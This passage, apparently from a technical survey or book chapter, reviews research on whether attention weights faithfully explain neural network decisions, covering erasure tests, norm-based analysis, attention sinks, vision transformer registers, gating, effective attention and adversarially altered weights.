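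### Erasing vectors until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith tested attention weights against the encoded vectors instead of the original words, and judged rankings of the vectors by their effect on the model's decision.

Serrano and Smith trained models on four datasets, one of questions in ten topics and three of reviews with five or ten possible ratings. Some models were hierarchical attention networks, whose final attention layer weights sentences, while others had a single attention layer over all the words. They built each kind with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder, and no encoder. The recurrent encoder could mix information across the whole sequence, while the convolutional one could reach only two neighbors on either side. Without an encoder, the attention layer weighted vectors that contained no context.

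Their simplest test, described earlier, zeroes either the highest attention weight or another chosen at random. Zeroing the highest weight usually changed the predicted probabilities more, and in the exceptions the two weights tended to be close. Attention weights are therefore better than chance at indicating which inputs to the attention layer matter. However, in the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders, 84% to 90% of documents kept the same decision after either erasure, although many of these documents had ten sentences or fewer.

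Serrano and Smith then ran an erasure test, removing items one after another until the decision changed. They compared four rankings:

- the attention weights
- the gradient, meaning how fast the winning class's probability rises when an item's attention weight rises slightly
- the gradient multiplied by the attention weight
- a random order

This gradient differs from the one Jain and Wallace used because it concerns the weight on an encoded vector instead of a word. The output layer in these models is linear up to the final softmax, so the gradient measures how strongly an item's vector favors the winning class over the others. It corresponds to θ·hₜ, the factor in the contribution formula that a heat map leaves out. Multiplying it by the attention weight gives the item's contribution to the winning class's lead.

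The attention ranking usually did better than the random order but often did worse than the gradient ranking. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking changed the decision in fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In ten of these 16 models, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in more than half of the documents. The product ranking was often slightly better, but the gradient ranking came close to it even though it ignores the size of the attention weights.

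Even the better rankings often required a surprising number of removals to change a decision. In some models, the typical document kept its label until nearly everything had been removed. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to the encoder mixing information between inputs, and the comparison between encoders supports this explanation. Among the models with one attention layer over all the words, decisions changed after far fewer removals with convolutional encoders than with recurrent ones, and after fewer still with no encoder. The difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was smaller in the hierarchical networks, probably because a document has few sentences, so a convolution over neighboring sentences covers much of it.

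The models without encoders were somewhat less accurate, and even random removals often changed their decisions quickly, which suggests that their decisions were simply more fragile. Comparing rankings within each model is therefore better evidence of how well attention explains decisions than how early the decisions change. Without an encoder, attention weights did about as well as the gradient, or better. The product ranking was still often more efficient, as expected, because the items' own class scores still differ.

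### When measures of importance disagree with each other

Comparing attention with gradients assumes that gradients are a reasonable standard. Jain and Wallace did not claim that gradients or leave-one-out give the true importance of a word, and they acknowledged a problem with Kendall's τ. Most words in a review hardly matter, so their ranking is close to arbitrary, but τ counts pairs of these words as much as any other pair. This noise could make attention look worse than it is.

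Jain and Wallace replied that noise should affect the other measures equally, yet with the bidirectional LSTM, gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either. On average, τ between gradients and leave-one-out was more than 0.2 higher than between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than between attention and gradients. SNLI was the only exception. Noise also would not explain the averaging encoder's better results.

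*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this pattern holds for newer methods and for transformers. It compared LIME with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one; DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input; and Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, versions of SHAP built on those two. Each method explained predictions on 500 test examples from each of five datasets, made by DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and by a bidirectional LSTM like Jain and Wallace's. Because DistilBERT has several layers of attention, the study used attention rollout to combine them into one score per token.

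| Average τ | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| The other methods among themselves | 0.43 | 0.11 |

The averages in the bottom row exclude comparisons between a SHAP version and the method it builds on. For DistilBERT, attention agreed with the other methods slightly better than they agreed with each other. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which are supposed to approximate the same quantity, had an average τ between 0.04 and 0.18, depending on the dataset. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging explanations by whether they agree. By that standard, at most one of these methods could be close to the right answer for the transformer, and there would be no way to tell which one.

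This objection is strong for transformers but weaker against Jain and Wallace's original result. For the bidirectional LSTM on IMDB reviews, the τ between unrelated methods ranged from 0.56 to 0.74, while the τ between attention and each of those methods was only 0.20 to 0.25. LIME, one of the methods that agreed, uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so a shared reliance on gradients cannot explain all of the agreement. On SNLI, by contrast, attention agreed with the other methods about as well as they agreed with each other, which matches the exception in Jain and Wallace's data.

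An extended version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), shows that a low τ can be misleading. For one film review sentence, nearly all the methods marked "technically" as important to DistilBERT and their heat maps looked broadly alike, yet the average τ between the methods was 0.01. Comparing only the top few words would reduce the noise, but the result would depend on how many words were compared. There may also be no single correct ranking. For example, if two words contradict each other and the model detects the contradiction, neither word is obviously more important.

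As an alternative, Neely and colleagues recommended diagnostic tests of the explanations themselves in 2021. The extended version suggests trying several methods and having people judge which explanations fit their intuition, possibly alongside such tests. Human judgment can help choose a readable explanation, but it measures plausibility, so it cannot show which of the disagreeing methods is faithful.

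Neely and colleagues also trained the bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT with equal attention weights for all inputs. The LSTM lost at most 0.8 percentage points of accuracy on any dataset, and none on IMDB. Learned attention weights evidently add little when the encoder can already collect evidence from the whole text. DistilBERT, which relies on its attention layers to combine information across inputs, lost 18 points on one of the inference datasets.

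### Information in the encoded vectors

The results so far favor simple encoders, but Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) obtained their best results with a recurrent one in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They measured mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They reasoned that if attention works as an explanation of its own inputs, the vectors with the highest weights should have the most mutual information with the model's output.

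For each dataset, they collected the vector with the highest attention weight in every test text, then the vector with the second-highest weight, and so on. They clustered similar vectors to make the mutual information possible to estimate, and calculated it separately for each rank. They then used a version of Kendall's τ that gives more importance to the top ranks to check whether mutual information fell along with attention.

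Wen and colleagues tested three encoders: a bidirectional LSTM, a convolutional network and a network that processes each word separately. They combined these with additive attention, dot-product attention and "deep" attention, which computes the scores with a stack of ReLU layers. Across all encoders and datasets, the average τ was 0.80 for additive attention, 0.74 for deep attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention. The two best combinations were additive attention on the bidirectional LSTM (0.92) and on the convolutional network (0.88).

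Jain and Wallace had found little difference between additive and dot-product attention when they compared the weights with words. The scoring function may therefore matter more for finding informative vectors than for identifying the words their information came from. The classification models in the 2022 study have no query, so their dot-product attention can score a vector only by a weighted sum of its entries, while additive attention applies a small neural network.

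To test whether the attention layer produced the match, Wen and colleagues retrained parts of the best combination. When they kept the encoded vectors fixed and trained a new attention layer, τ stayed the same or rose slightly. When they fixed the attention scores and trained the rest of the network, τ fell on all eleven datasets, by 0.07 to 1.70. This suggests that the attention layer learns to find informative vectors, and that the encoder doesn't reliably move information to the positions with large weights. The match was also worse in models whose weights were nearly equal, so small differences in shade on a heat map mean little.

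This is consistent with the finding that recurrent encoders make heat maps of words unreliable. If the vector at "of" has absorbed the evidence from "waste", it is informative about the label, and a high weight on it would count as a success in this study. The method also pools vectors from many texts before measuring, so a high τ means that highly weighted vectors are informative on the whole, but in any one review a vector with a lower weight may have mattered more. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis connects the output only to the vectors entering the attention layer, and that a complete explanation would have to connect the output to the model's input.

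## What the weights multiply: the size and sign of value vectors

A heat map of attention weights doesn't show how long each value vector is or which class it favors. A weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.05 to the sum, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 4 adds one of length 0.4. Yet the heat map shows the first as five times as important. This problem would remain even without context mixing, when each vector holds information only from its own word.

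### Norm-based analysis

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. In a transformer, a head averages its value vectors and then multiplies the result by an output matrix Wₒ. Both steps are linear, so the head's output for position i is a weighted sum of transformed vectors:

yᵢ = αᵢ₁ f(x₁) + … + αᵢₙ f(xₙ), where f(x) = (xWᵥ + bᵥ)Wₒ

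Here xⱼ is the vector that enters the layer at position j, and bᵥ is a learned constant. Norm-based analysis replaces the weight αᵢⱼ with ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, the length of the vector that position j adds. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The correction matters only if the lengths differ, as they do in BERT. Within a head, the standard deviation of the length ‖f(x)‖ was on average 22% of the mean. In one head of the second layer, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

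Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues reported in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) that BERT's separator tokens, which mark the end of each text segment, receive very large weights, although changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions of hidden words. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through BERT's 144 heads and found that separators and punctuation added little when measured by norm. The separators' vectors were short where their weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token at the start of the input, −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

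Common words also had shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank, which is higher for rarer words, and its vector length was 0.75, while frequency rank and attention weight were almost unrelated (0.06). A heat map of weights therefore tends to exaggerate the contribution of words such as "the".

Kobayashi and colleagues compared word alignments from a German-to-English transformer with alignments made by people, using an error rate where 0 is a perfect match. They matched each English word to the German word with the largest attention weight or norm, either at the step that produced the English word or at the next step, which takes that word as input.

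| Error rate | Weights | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| Step that produces the word, best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Step that takes the word as input, best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Step that takes the word as input, average over layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |

The best norm-based result beat one standard alignment program (error rate 28.4) but not another (21.0). Norms helped mainly because the end-of-sentence token received large weights but had short vectors. Choosing the right step and layer made a larger difference, but that choice is hard without reference alignments. Selecting the layer with the highest average norm picked out the best layer for the input step but gave an error rate of 83.0 for the output step. Agreement with human alignments also tests plausibility, not faithfulness, so the better argument that norms are faithful is the algebra, which shows what the head adds up.

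The constant bᵥ causes a problem in that algebra. Because the weights sum to 1, bᵥ adds the same vector to the output however the head distributes its attention. But it still affects every token's norm, so a token whose own information is zero can appear to contribute. Kobayashi and colleagues left out another constant, added after the heads, because it has nothing to do with interactions between tokens. The same reasoning would apply to bᵥ.

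A vector's norm also doesn't depend on its direction. In the three-token example, let θ be (1, 0) and let the value vectors be (0.1, 0), (3, 0) and (−2, 0), which gives the class scores used before. Multiplying weights by lengths gives 0.07, 0.73 and 0.18, the correct sizes of the contributions. If the first vector is instead (0.1, 3), its class score is still 0.1, because the second entry of θ is zero, but its weighted length rises to 2.00, far above the other two. A long vector may affect some later computation while contributing little to this decision.

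### Attention sinks

Large weights on uninformative tokens are also common in models other than BERT. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) averaged the attention weights of Llama-2-7B, which generates text one token at a time, over 256 sentences. Above the bottom two layers, heads consistently put heavy weight on the first token, whatever it was. They called such tokens attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports the same behavior in vision transformers and in models that combine text with images.

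The usual explanation is that the softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1, even at positions where the head may have nothing useful to add. The head can leave the output nearly unchanged by putting most of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. In a text generator, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the first token is the only one available at every position and the easiest for training to turn into a sink.

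Xiao and colleagues tested whether the first tokens matter for their meaning. To save memory, they let Llama-2-13B use only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model's predictions depend on having tokens in those positions but hardly on what the tokens are. On a heat map, however, a high attention weight on the first word makes that word look important.

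*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) explains why the sink's value vector has to be small. If a head puts all its weight on one token and should add nothing, that token's value vector must be exactly zero. If the sink gets slightly less than all the weight, the other tokens can cancel its contribution, but only if its value vector is short. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.9 and the other value vectors have lengths of at most 4. Together the other tokens add a vector no longer than 0.4, which can cancel the sink's contribution only if the sink's value vector is no longer than about 0.44. The paper also describes a single head trained to suppress its output for certain queries. The head developed a sink whose value vector shrank almost to zero.

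*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves the link between sinks and softmax for a similar task, in which the model must combine information from the context when it reaches a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. A softmax model needs a sink to do this, but a model that computes its weights with a ReLU can do it without one because its weights don't have to sum to 1.

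A sink's weight does have a meaning, though it has little to do with the first word. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the sink's value vector as zero and rewrites the head's output as

output = (1 − α₀) × (weighted average of the other value vectors)

where α₀ is the sink's weight and the weights inside the average again sum to 1. A sink weight of 0.9 reduces the head's output to a tenth of that average. The bright first column of a heat map therefore shows how little the head adds at each position.

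Norm-based analysis gives the sink almost no importance because its weighted vector is so short. Serrano and Smith's zeroing test would rate it as very important, because zeroing α₀ and rescaling the other weights makes the output ten times as large. The norms alone don't show that the sink controls the strength of the whole head.

### Artifacts and registers in vision transformers

Attention maps from vision transformers often have bright spots on empty background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced them to a few patches whose output vectors are about ten times as long as the rest. In the largest version of DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, about 2% of patches had these long vectors, which appeared around layer 15 of 40 and only after a third of training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them. The patches usually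 looked much like their neighbors.

To learn what these vectors contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single patch vectors. Long vectors were worse than ordinary ones for predicting the patch's position (23% correct, against 42%) and for reconstructing its pixels, but much better for classifying the whole image. A classifier using one long vector identified the aircraft model in 79% of photographs, compared with 17% for one using an ordinary vector. The network had apparently discarded the local contents of redundant patches and reused their positions to store information about the whole image.

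These artifacts therefore differ from a sink with an empty value vector, though researchers often discuss the two together. Darcet and colleagues measured the patches' vectors at the network's output, which doesn't establish how long their value vectors were in each head. Still, a large weight on a patch of blank sky may correctly show that the head took information from that position. It would be a mistake to think that the information came from the sky itself, and multiplying the weight by a norm would not correct that mistake.

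Darcet and colleagues added register tokens to the input, which are learned vectors that correspond to no part of the image and that the network discards at the end. One register removed the visible artifacts, though the researchers used four in their main experiments. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, stayed the same or changed slightly. The smoother maps helped LOST, a method that finds objects without labels, when it was used with DINOv2 and with DeiT-III, a network trained on labels. Its score on one dataset rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT-III. With OpenCLIP, which was trained on images with captions, the score fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

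Adding registers requires training a new network. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) presents a method for existing networks that finds the neurons that create the long vectors and edits their activations while the network runs.

### Sink tokens, learned sink terms and gates

Developers have tried several ways to move the surplus weight off the first word. Xiao and colleagues trained small models with a learned placeholder at the start of every text. Attention then concentrated on the placeholder in every layer, and other early tokens received less. A heat map of such a model can omit the placeholder because it isn't part of the text, but rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 would hide how little some heads add.

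Another approach changes the softmax itself by adding a term to its denominator:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than 1. If b is 0, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.610, 0.225 and 0.083, while scores of −4, −5 and −6 give 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002. An ordinary softmax would give both sets of scores the same weights. On a fixed color scale, a heat map of the second set would be almost blank, which correctly shows that no token was a good match. Xiao and colleagues fixed b at 0 and found that their model still relied on its first tokens.

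*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test in which each head learned its own b, as in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. The learned term took much of the surplus weight in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. The developers left the term out of their final design, partly for this reason and partly because it added complexity. A model with a learned sink term can therefore still have sinks in its attention maps.

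Gated attention has had a stronger effect. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the vector at the query's position. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the average weight on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. The gated model also predicted text slightly better.

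The sink nearly disappeared only when each head had another way to reduce its own output for a particular query, which supports the idea that sinks serve this purpose. Less flexible gates left more of the attention weight on the first token: 30.1% when all heads shared one set of gate values, 29.7% when the gate was applied to the value vectors before averaging, and 36.4% when the gate was the same for every input. When Qiu and colleagues kept the gate at 0.5 or above, so that it could no longer reduce a head's output to near zero, 45.1% remained.

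Gating makes attention heat maps cleaner, but they don't show the gate itself. In an ordinary transformer, a head that contributes little puts most of its weight on the first token. In a gated transformer, the same head can put a large weight on a real word, because the weights still sum to 1 and the gate shrinks the output separately. If "waste" has a weight of 0.8 and the gate is 0.02, the head adds only 1.6% of the word's value vector. Gates this small are plausible, since the average gate value in the model was 0.116. A norm-based map of a gated model therefore has to include the gate along with the attention weight and the size of the value vector.

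### Evidence against the predicted class

Norms and attention weights are never negative, so neither can mark evidence against the predicted class. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) took the input item that each explanation ranked highest and measured how often the explanation got the direction of that item's effect wrong.

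Their test is a form of leave-one-out for the input x* with the largest score in absolute value, where p is the probability of the predicted class:

ΔC = p(x) − p(x without x*)

ΔC is positive if x* supports the prediction. A violation occurs when the explanation's score for x* and ΔC have opposite signs. Raw attention therefore produces a violation whenever removing the most heavily weighted input makes the model more confident. The first token in the earlier example would count as a violation because zeroing its weight raised the class score by 1.03.

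Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets, for tasks that included sentiment, topics, paraphrases and questions about images. Of their eight models, four had a recurrent or convolutional text encoder with additive or dot-product attention, two were non-transformer models that answered questions about images, and two, VisualBERT and LXMERT, were transformers for text and images. They averaged the results over three ways of removing an input: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero and replacing it with a mask.

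| Violation rate | Other models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weight | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × vector norm | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |

For transformers, raw attention was barely better than random scores. Using norms helped only a little, as expected, because norms can change which input ranks highest but not the sign of its score. The best simple correction was multiplying each weight by its gradient, as in Serrano and Smith's product ranking.

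A further experiment separated two effects of the gradient. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 31%. Using only the gradient's sign reduced the rate to 16%. This keeps the same input ranked first but lets its score be negative. Using only the gradient's size reduced the rate to 15%. This keeps all scores positive but can change which input ranks first. Using both reduced the rate to 2%. For questions about images, the corresponding rates were 40%, 27%, 25% and 6%. So raw attention often highlights the wrong input, as well as giving the right one the wrong sign.

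The test somewhat favors this correction, because multiplying a weight by its gradient estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero, which is one of the three ways Liu and colleagues removed inputs. The test also counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one, and it checks only the top-ranked input. But it detects errors that the usual tests miss. When Liu and colleagues compared groups of examples with more and fewer violations, scores such as comprehensiveness hardly differed, probably because they are computed by removing many inputs at once, which hides a mistake about one of them.

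In the transformers, Liu and colleagues found that multiplying the last layer's attention weights by their gradients got the sign right more often but ranked the inputs less accurately. Violations fell from 45.4% to 28.7%, but the correlation between the size of an input's score and the effect of removing it fell from 0.36 to 0.13. A method that combines gradient-weighted attention from all layers did better on both measures, with a violation rate of 21.2% and a correlation of 0.43. Outside transformers, violations increased for almost every method as Liu and colleagues added non-linear layers to their text classifiers.

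### What norms and gradients cannot correct

Using norms corrects for vectors that are too short to matter, and using gradients also accounts for which class a vector supports, but both methods still assign the result to positions. In the simplified encoder from the "what a waste of time" example, every position had a weight of 0.2, and the class score of 1.4 consisted of 0.8 from the position of "waste" and 0.6 from the other four combined. Multiplying the weights by their gradients gives the same numbers. This method therefore assigns 43% of the score to words that supply no evidence, because the encoder has copied the evidence into their vectors.

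Neither correction includes the effect an input has by changing the weights of other inputs. Norm-based analysis also stops at the output of the attention operation, before the skip connection and the feed-forward network. Kobayashi and colleagues left the rest of the transformer to future work.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by switching off heads. Switching off a head shows whether it affects the output, which an attention map can't show. But a small effect doesn't prove that the head did nothing, since another head may perform the same function or later parts of the network may compensate for its absence.

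## Different attention weights that give the same prediction

An explanation based on attention weights seems to imply that other weights would have led to another decision. In an attention-pooling classifier this is often false, for a simple algebraic reason. Write sₜ for θ·hₜ, the class score that input t has on its own, so that the class score of the whole text is α₁s₁ + … + αₙsₙ. Now add a number δₜ to each weight. The weights still sum to 1 and the class score stays exactly the same if

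δ₁ + … + δₙ = 0 and δ₁s₁ + … + δₙsₙ = 0

Two equations in n unknowns leave n − 2 independent directions in which the weights can change. (If all the inputs have the same class score, the second equation adds nothing and there are n − 1.) The IMDB film reviews that Jain and Wallace used have 179 words on average, and a review of that length leaves 177 directions. The only other limit is that no weight can be negative.

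The three-token example has one free direction, along which the weights can change without changing the class score. Its weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 gave a score of 0.62. Weights of 0, 0.524 and 0.476 give the same score, and so do 0.820, 0.180 and 0. The first token could therefore have any weight from 0 to 0.82 without affecting the decision, as long as the other two weights change to match.

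In practice, the weights can vary even more, because a change of 0.01 in a probability doesn't matter. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a class score of −4.6, and any weights that keep the score below −3.9 keep the probability within 0.01 of its original value. At a probability of 0.5, the score can move by only 0.04 in either direction, so confident predictions are much easier to preserve than uncertain ones.

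### Transformer heads and effective attention

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved a stronger result for transformers. Different weights can give a head exactly the same output vector, in which case nothing later in the network can differ either. The head's output at one position is a weighted sum of the transformed vectors f(x₁) to f(xₙ), so a change to the weights has no effect if

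δ₁ + … + δₙ = 0 and δ₁f(x₁) + … + δₙf(xₙ) = 0

BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so the second condition amounts to at most 64 equations, however long the text is. A text of 128 tokens leaves at least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 free directions, and one of 512 tokens leaves at least 447. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so the weights can always move a small step in any of these directions, though the step must be very small if one token has nearly all the weight.

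Brunner and colleagues split each position's attention weights into two perpendicular parts, one that adds nothing to the head's output and one that produces all of it. They proposed removing the first part and called the second effective attention. Any two sets of weights that give the same output have the same effective attention. Its entries can be negative and need not sum to 1.

When Brunner and colleagues ran Wikipedia passages through BERT, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens and became less correlated with it as texts grew longer. The large weights on separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention, which is consistent with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that these tokens have short value vectors. In one passage, the largest remaining weight between distant words connected the verb "make" to an earlier "them",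 which referred to the same people as the verb's object. Brunner and colleagues warn against concluding much from a single example.

Effective attention makes the weights unique, but it doesn't recover the ones the head used. In the three-token example, where each token's value vector is just its class score, effective attention is 0.005, 0.143 and −0.096. These are the class scores multiplied by 0.048, and the original weights affect only that factor. Value vectors with 64 entries preserve more of the original pattern, but effective attention is still the set of numbers with the smallest norm that would have produced the output.

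Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, object that negative weights are hard to interpret. They propose a variant called efficient attention, whose weights do sum to 1. They also claim to prove that these weights are never negative, but a small example contradicts this. If the value vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 3 and the attention weights are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, the efficient attention weights are 0.68, 0.42 and −0.10.

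Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found that the original proof counts alternative weights that no queries and keys could produce. A head computes its scores by multiplying a matrix of queries by a matrix of keys. If each key has 64 entries, the resulting matrix of scores has at most 64 linearly independent rows, which rules out many of the alternatives when the text is long. They conclude that the weights are closer to unique than the proof suggested, but still not unique.

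They also redesigned the head, making its value vectors as long as the token embeddings and adding the heads' outputs together instead of joining them end to end. With embeddings of 512 numbers, a head's output then determines its weights for texts of up to 512 tokens. On ten text classification datasets, the redesigned models performed about as well as ordinary ones. But a classifier's decision contains far less information than a head's output vector, so different weights can lead to the same decision even when each head's output determines its weights.

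### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace tested how much the attention weights in trained classifiers can change without much effect on the prediction. They kept the encoded vectors fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the predicted probabilities. For many texts this change was small, even when one word had originally received a large share of the attention. In the review containing "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006.

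They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones and still gave the same prediction. The output was allowed to move by 0.01, or by 0.05 in question answering, where there are more possible answers. They measured the difference between two sets of weights α and β by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(β ‖ m)

where m is the average of α and β, and KL(α ‖ m) is the sum of αₜ log(αₜ / mₜ) over the inputs. The divergence is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that have no word in common. In the three-token example, moving from the original weights to 0, 0.524 and 0.476 gives a divergence of 0.33, with no change in the score at all.

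For many texts, the search found attention weights that differed from the original ones by close to the maximum possible amount. In the "waste of time" review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" while the probability of a positive label stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading. They expected the search to be harder when one word had most of the attention, but this made only a slight difference.

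The exception was the diagnosis of diabetes from discharge summaries. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed its output a lot, and the search found only weights similar to the original ones. When it predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace again point to the few words that strongly indicate diabetes, and suspect that the model stops predicting diabetes when those words get too little attention.

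The algebra supports this explanation. The class score is a weighted average of the inputs' scores, so it can be high only if most of the weight is on inputs with high scores. When only a few words in the summary have high scores, few sets of weights give a high class score and many give a low one. By the same reasoning, context mixing makes alternative weights easier to find, because it spreads the evidence over more positions.

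### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the experiments that compared attention with gradients and leave-one-out, but not those that altered the weights. They pointed out that a network computes its attention weights using parameters trained together with the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace had bypassed these parameters and set the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Bibal and colleagues report that Ju and colleagues went further in 2021, arguing that a network altered in this way "cannot even be regarded as a trained model".

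Jain and Wallace had themselves acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. Setting weights by hand is still a reasonable way to test whether the output depends on them. Serrano and Smith also did this when they set the largest weight to zero, and researchers often have to force part of a system into an unnatural state to find out what depends on it. But changing the weights by hand cannot show that an equally good classifier would have given its users a different heat map, because that requires another trained classifier.

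Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides one possible explanation, and that finding another doesn't make it false. They weren't surprised that a search could find other ways to combine 179 numbers into a single score. They noted that shuffling had a larger effect on questions about CNN articles, where the model has many possible answers. Each additional answer adds another equation that the weights must satisfy.

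One of Jain and Wallace's own examples fits this objection well. Given "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", their model had to answer "Where is Sandra?" The search moved the attention from one "garden" to the other, and the output changed by 0.003. The new weights hardly explain the decision differently, since both words give the same answer. Naim and Asher point out that a film review may contain several favorable passages, each enough on its own for a positive label. Jain and Wallace had already argued that a model should then highlight all of them, but conceded that others might accept an explanation that is merely sufficient.

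The objection works less well for "waste" and "was". A second favorable passage is another reason to label a review positive, but the word "was" is no reason to label one negative. Moving attention from "waste" to "was" can leave the prediction unchanged only because the encoder has put evidence from other words at that position, so a reader who sees "was" highlighted learns nothing about the review.

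### Four tests of learned weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using the same kind of bidirectional LSTM and six of the same two-class datasets. The table shows F1 scores for the four datasets they used in most of the tests. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. In the anemia task, the model must tell chronic from acute cases.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
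|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-level network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-level network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-level network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-level network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

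The simplest test of whether the LSTM needs attention is to train it with equal weights on all words. On two further datasets, of news articles and newsgroup posts, this lowered F1 by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and excluded both datasets. One of them was the baseball and hockey dataset, on which Jain and Wallace had found the weakest agreement between attention and gradients. Part of the evidence against attention as explanation therefore came from a task where attention barely improved F1. A heat map for such a model looks like any other, so a user would not know to ignore it.

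Another test measures how much the weights vary between ordinary training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. On the diabetes data, the weights for summaries without diabetes varied so much between runs that the very different adversarial weights Jain and Wallace found for that class no longer seem remarkable. Each heat map may still be faithful to its own model, but a doctor who wanted to know which words generally indicate that a patient does not have diabetes would get a different answer from each run.

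Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the LSTM's attention weights in a simpler network. Like Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, this network processes each word separately, but its attention weights are fixed in advance for both training and testing. With the LSTM's weights, it did better on all four datasets than with weights it learned itself. It even did better than an LSTM with equal weights. The LSTM's attention weights are therefore not arbitrary, since a network that processes each word separately can also use them.

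This is good evidence that large weights tend to fall on informative words, but weaker evidence that they explain the LSTM's decisions. The LSTM processes the whole text before it computes its weights, so the weights can encode some of what it has inferred about the text. For example, if the LSTM classifies a mixed review as positive, extra weight on the praise would push the word-level network toward a positive prediction too. This would help the word-level network even if the LSTM's own output depended on evidence stored elsewhere.

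The last test answers the complaint about setting weights by hand. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete new LSTM, which they called the adversary, to imitate the original model's predictions while computing different attention weights. For each text, training minimized

TVD(new prediction, old prediction) − λ KL(new weights ‖ old weights)

TVD is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. A larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the weights. The adversary computes its weights with a single set of parameters for the whole dataset, so those parameters can't be fitted to each review separately.

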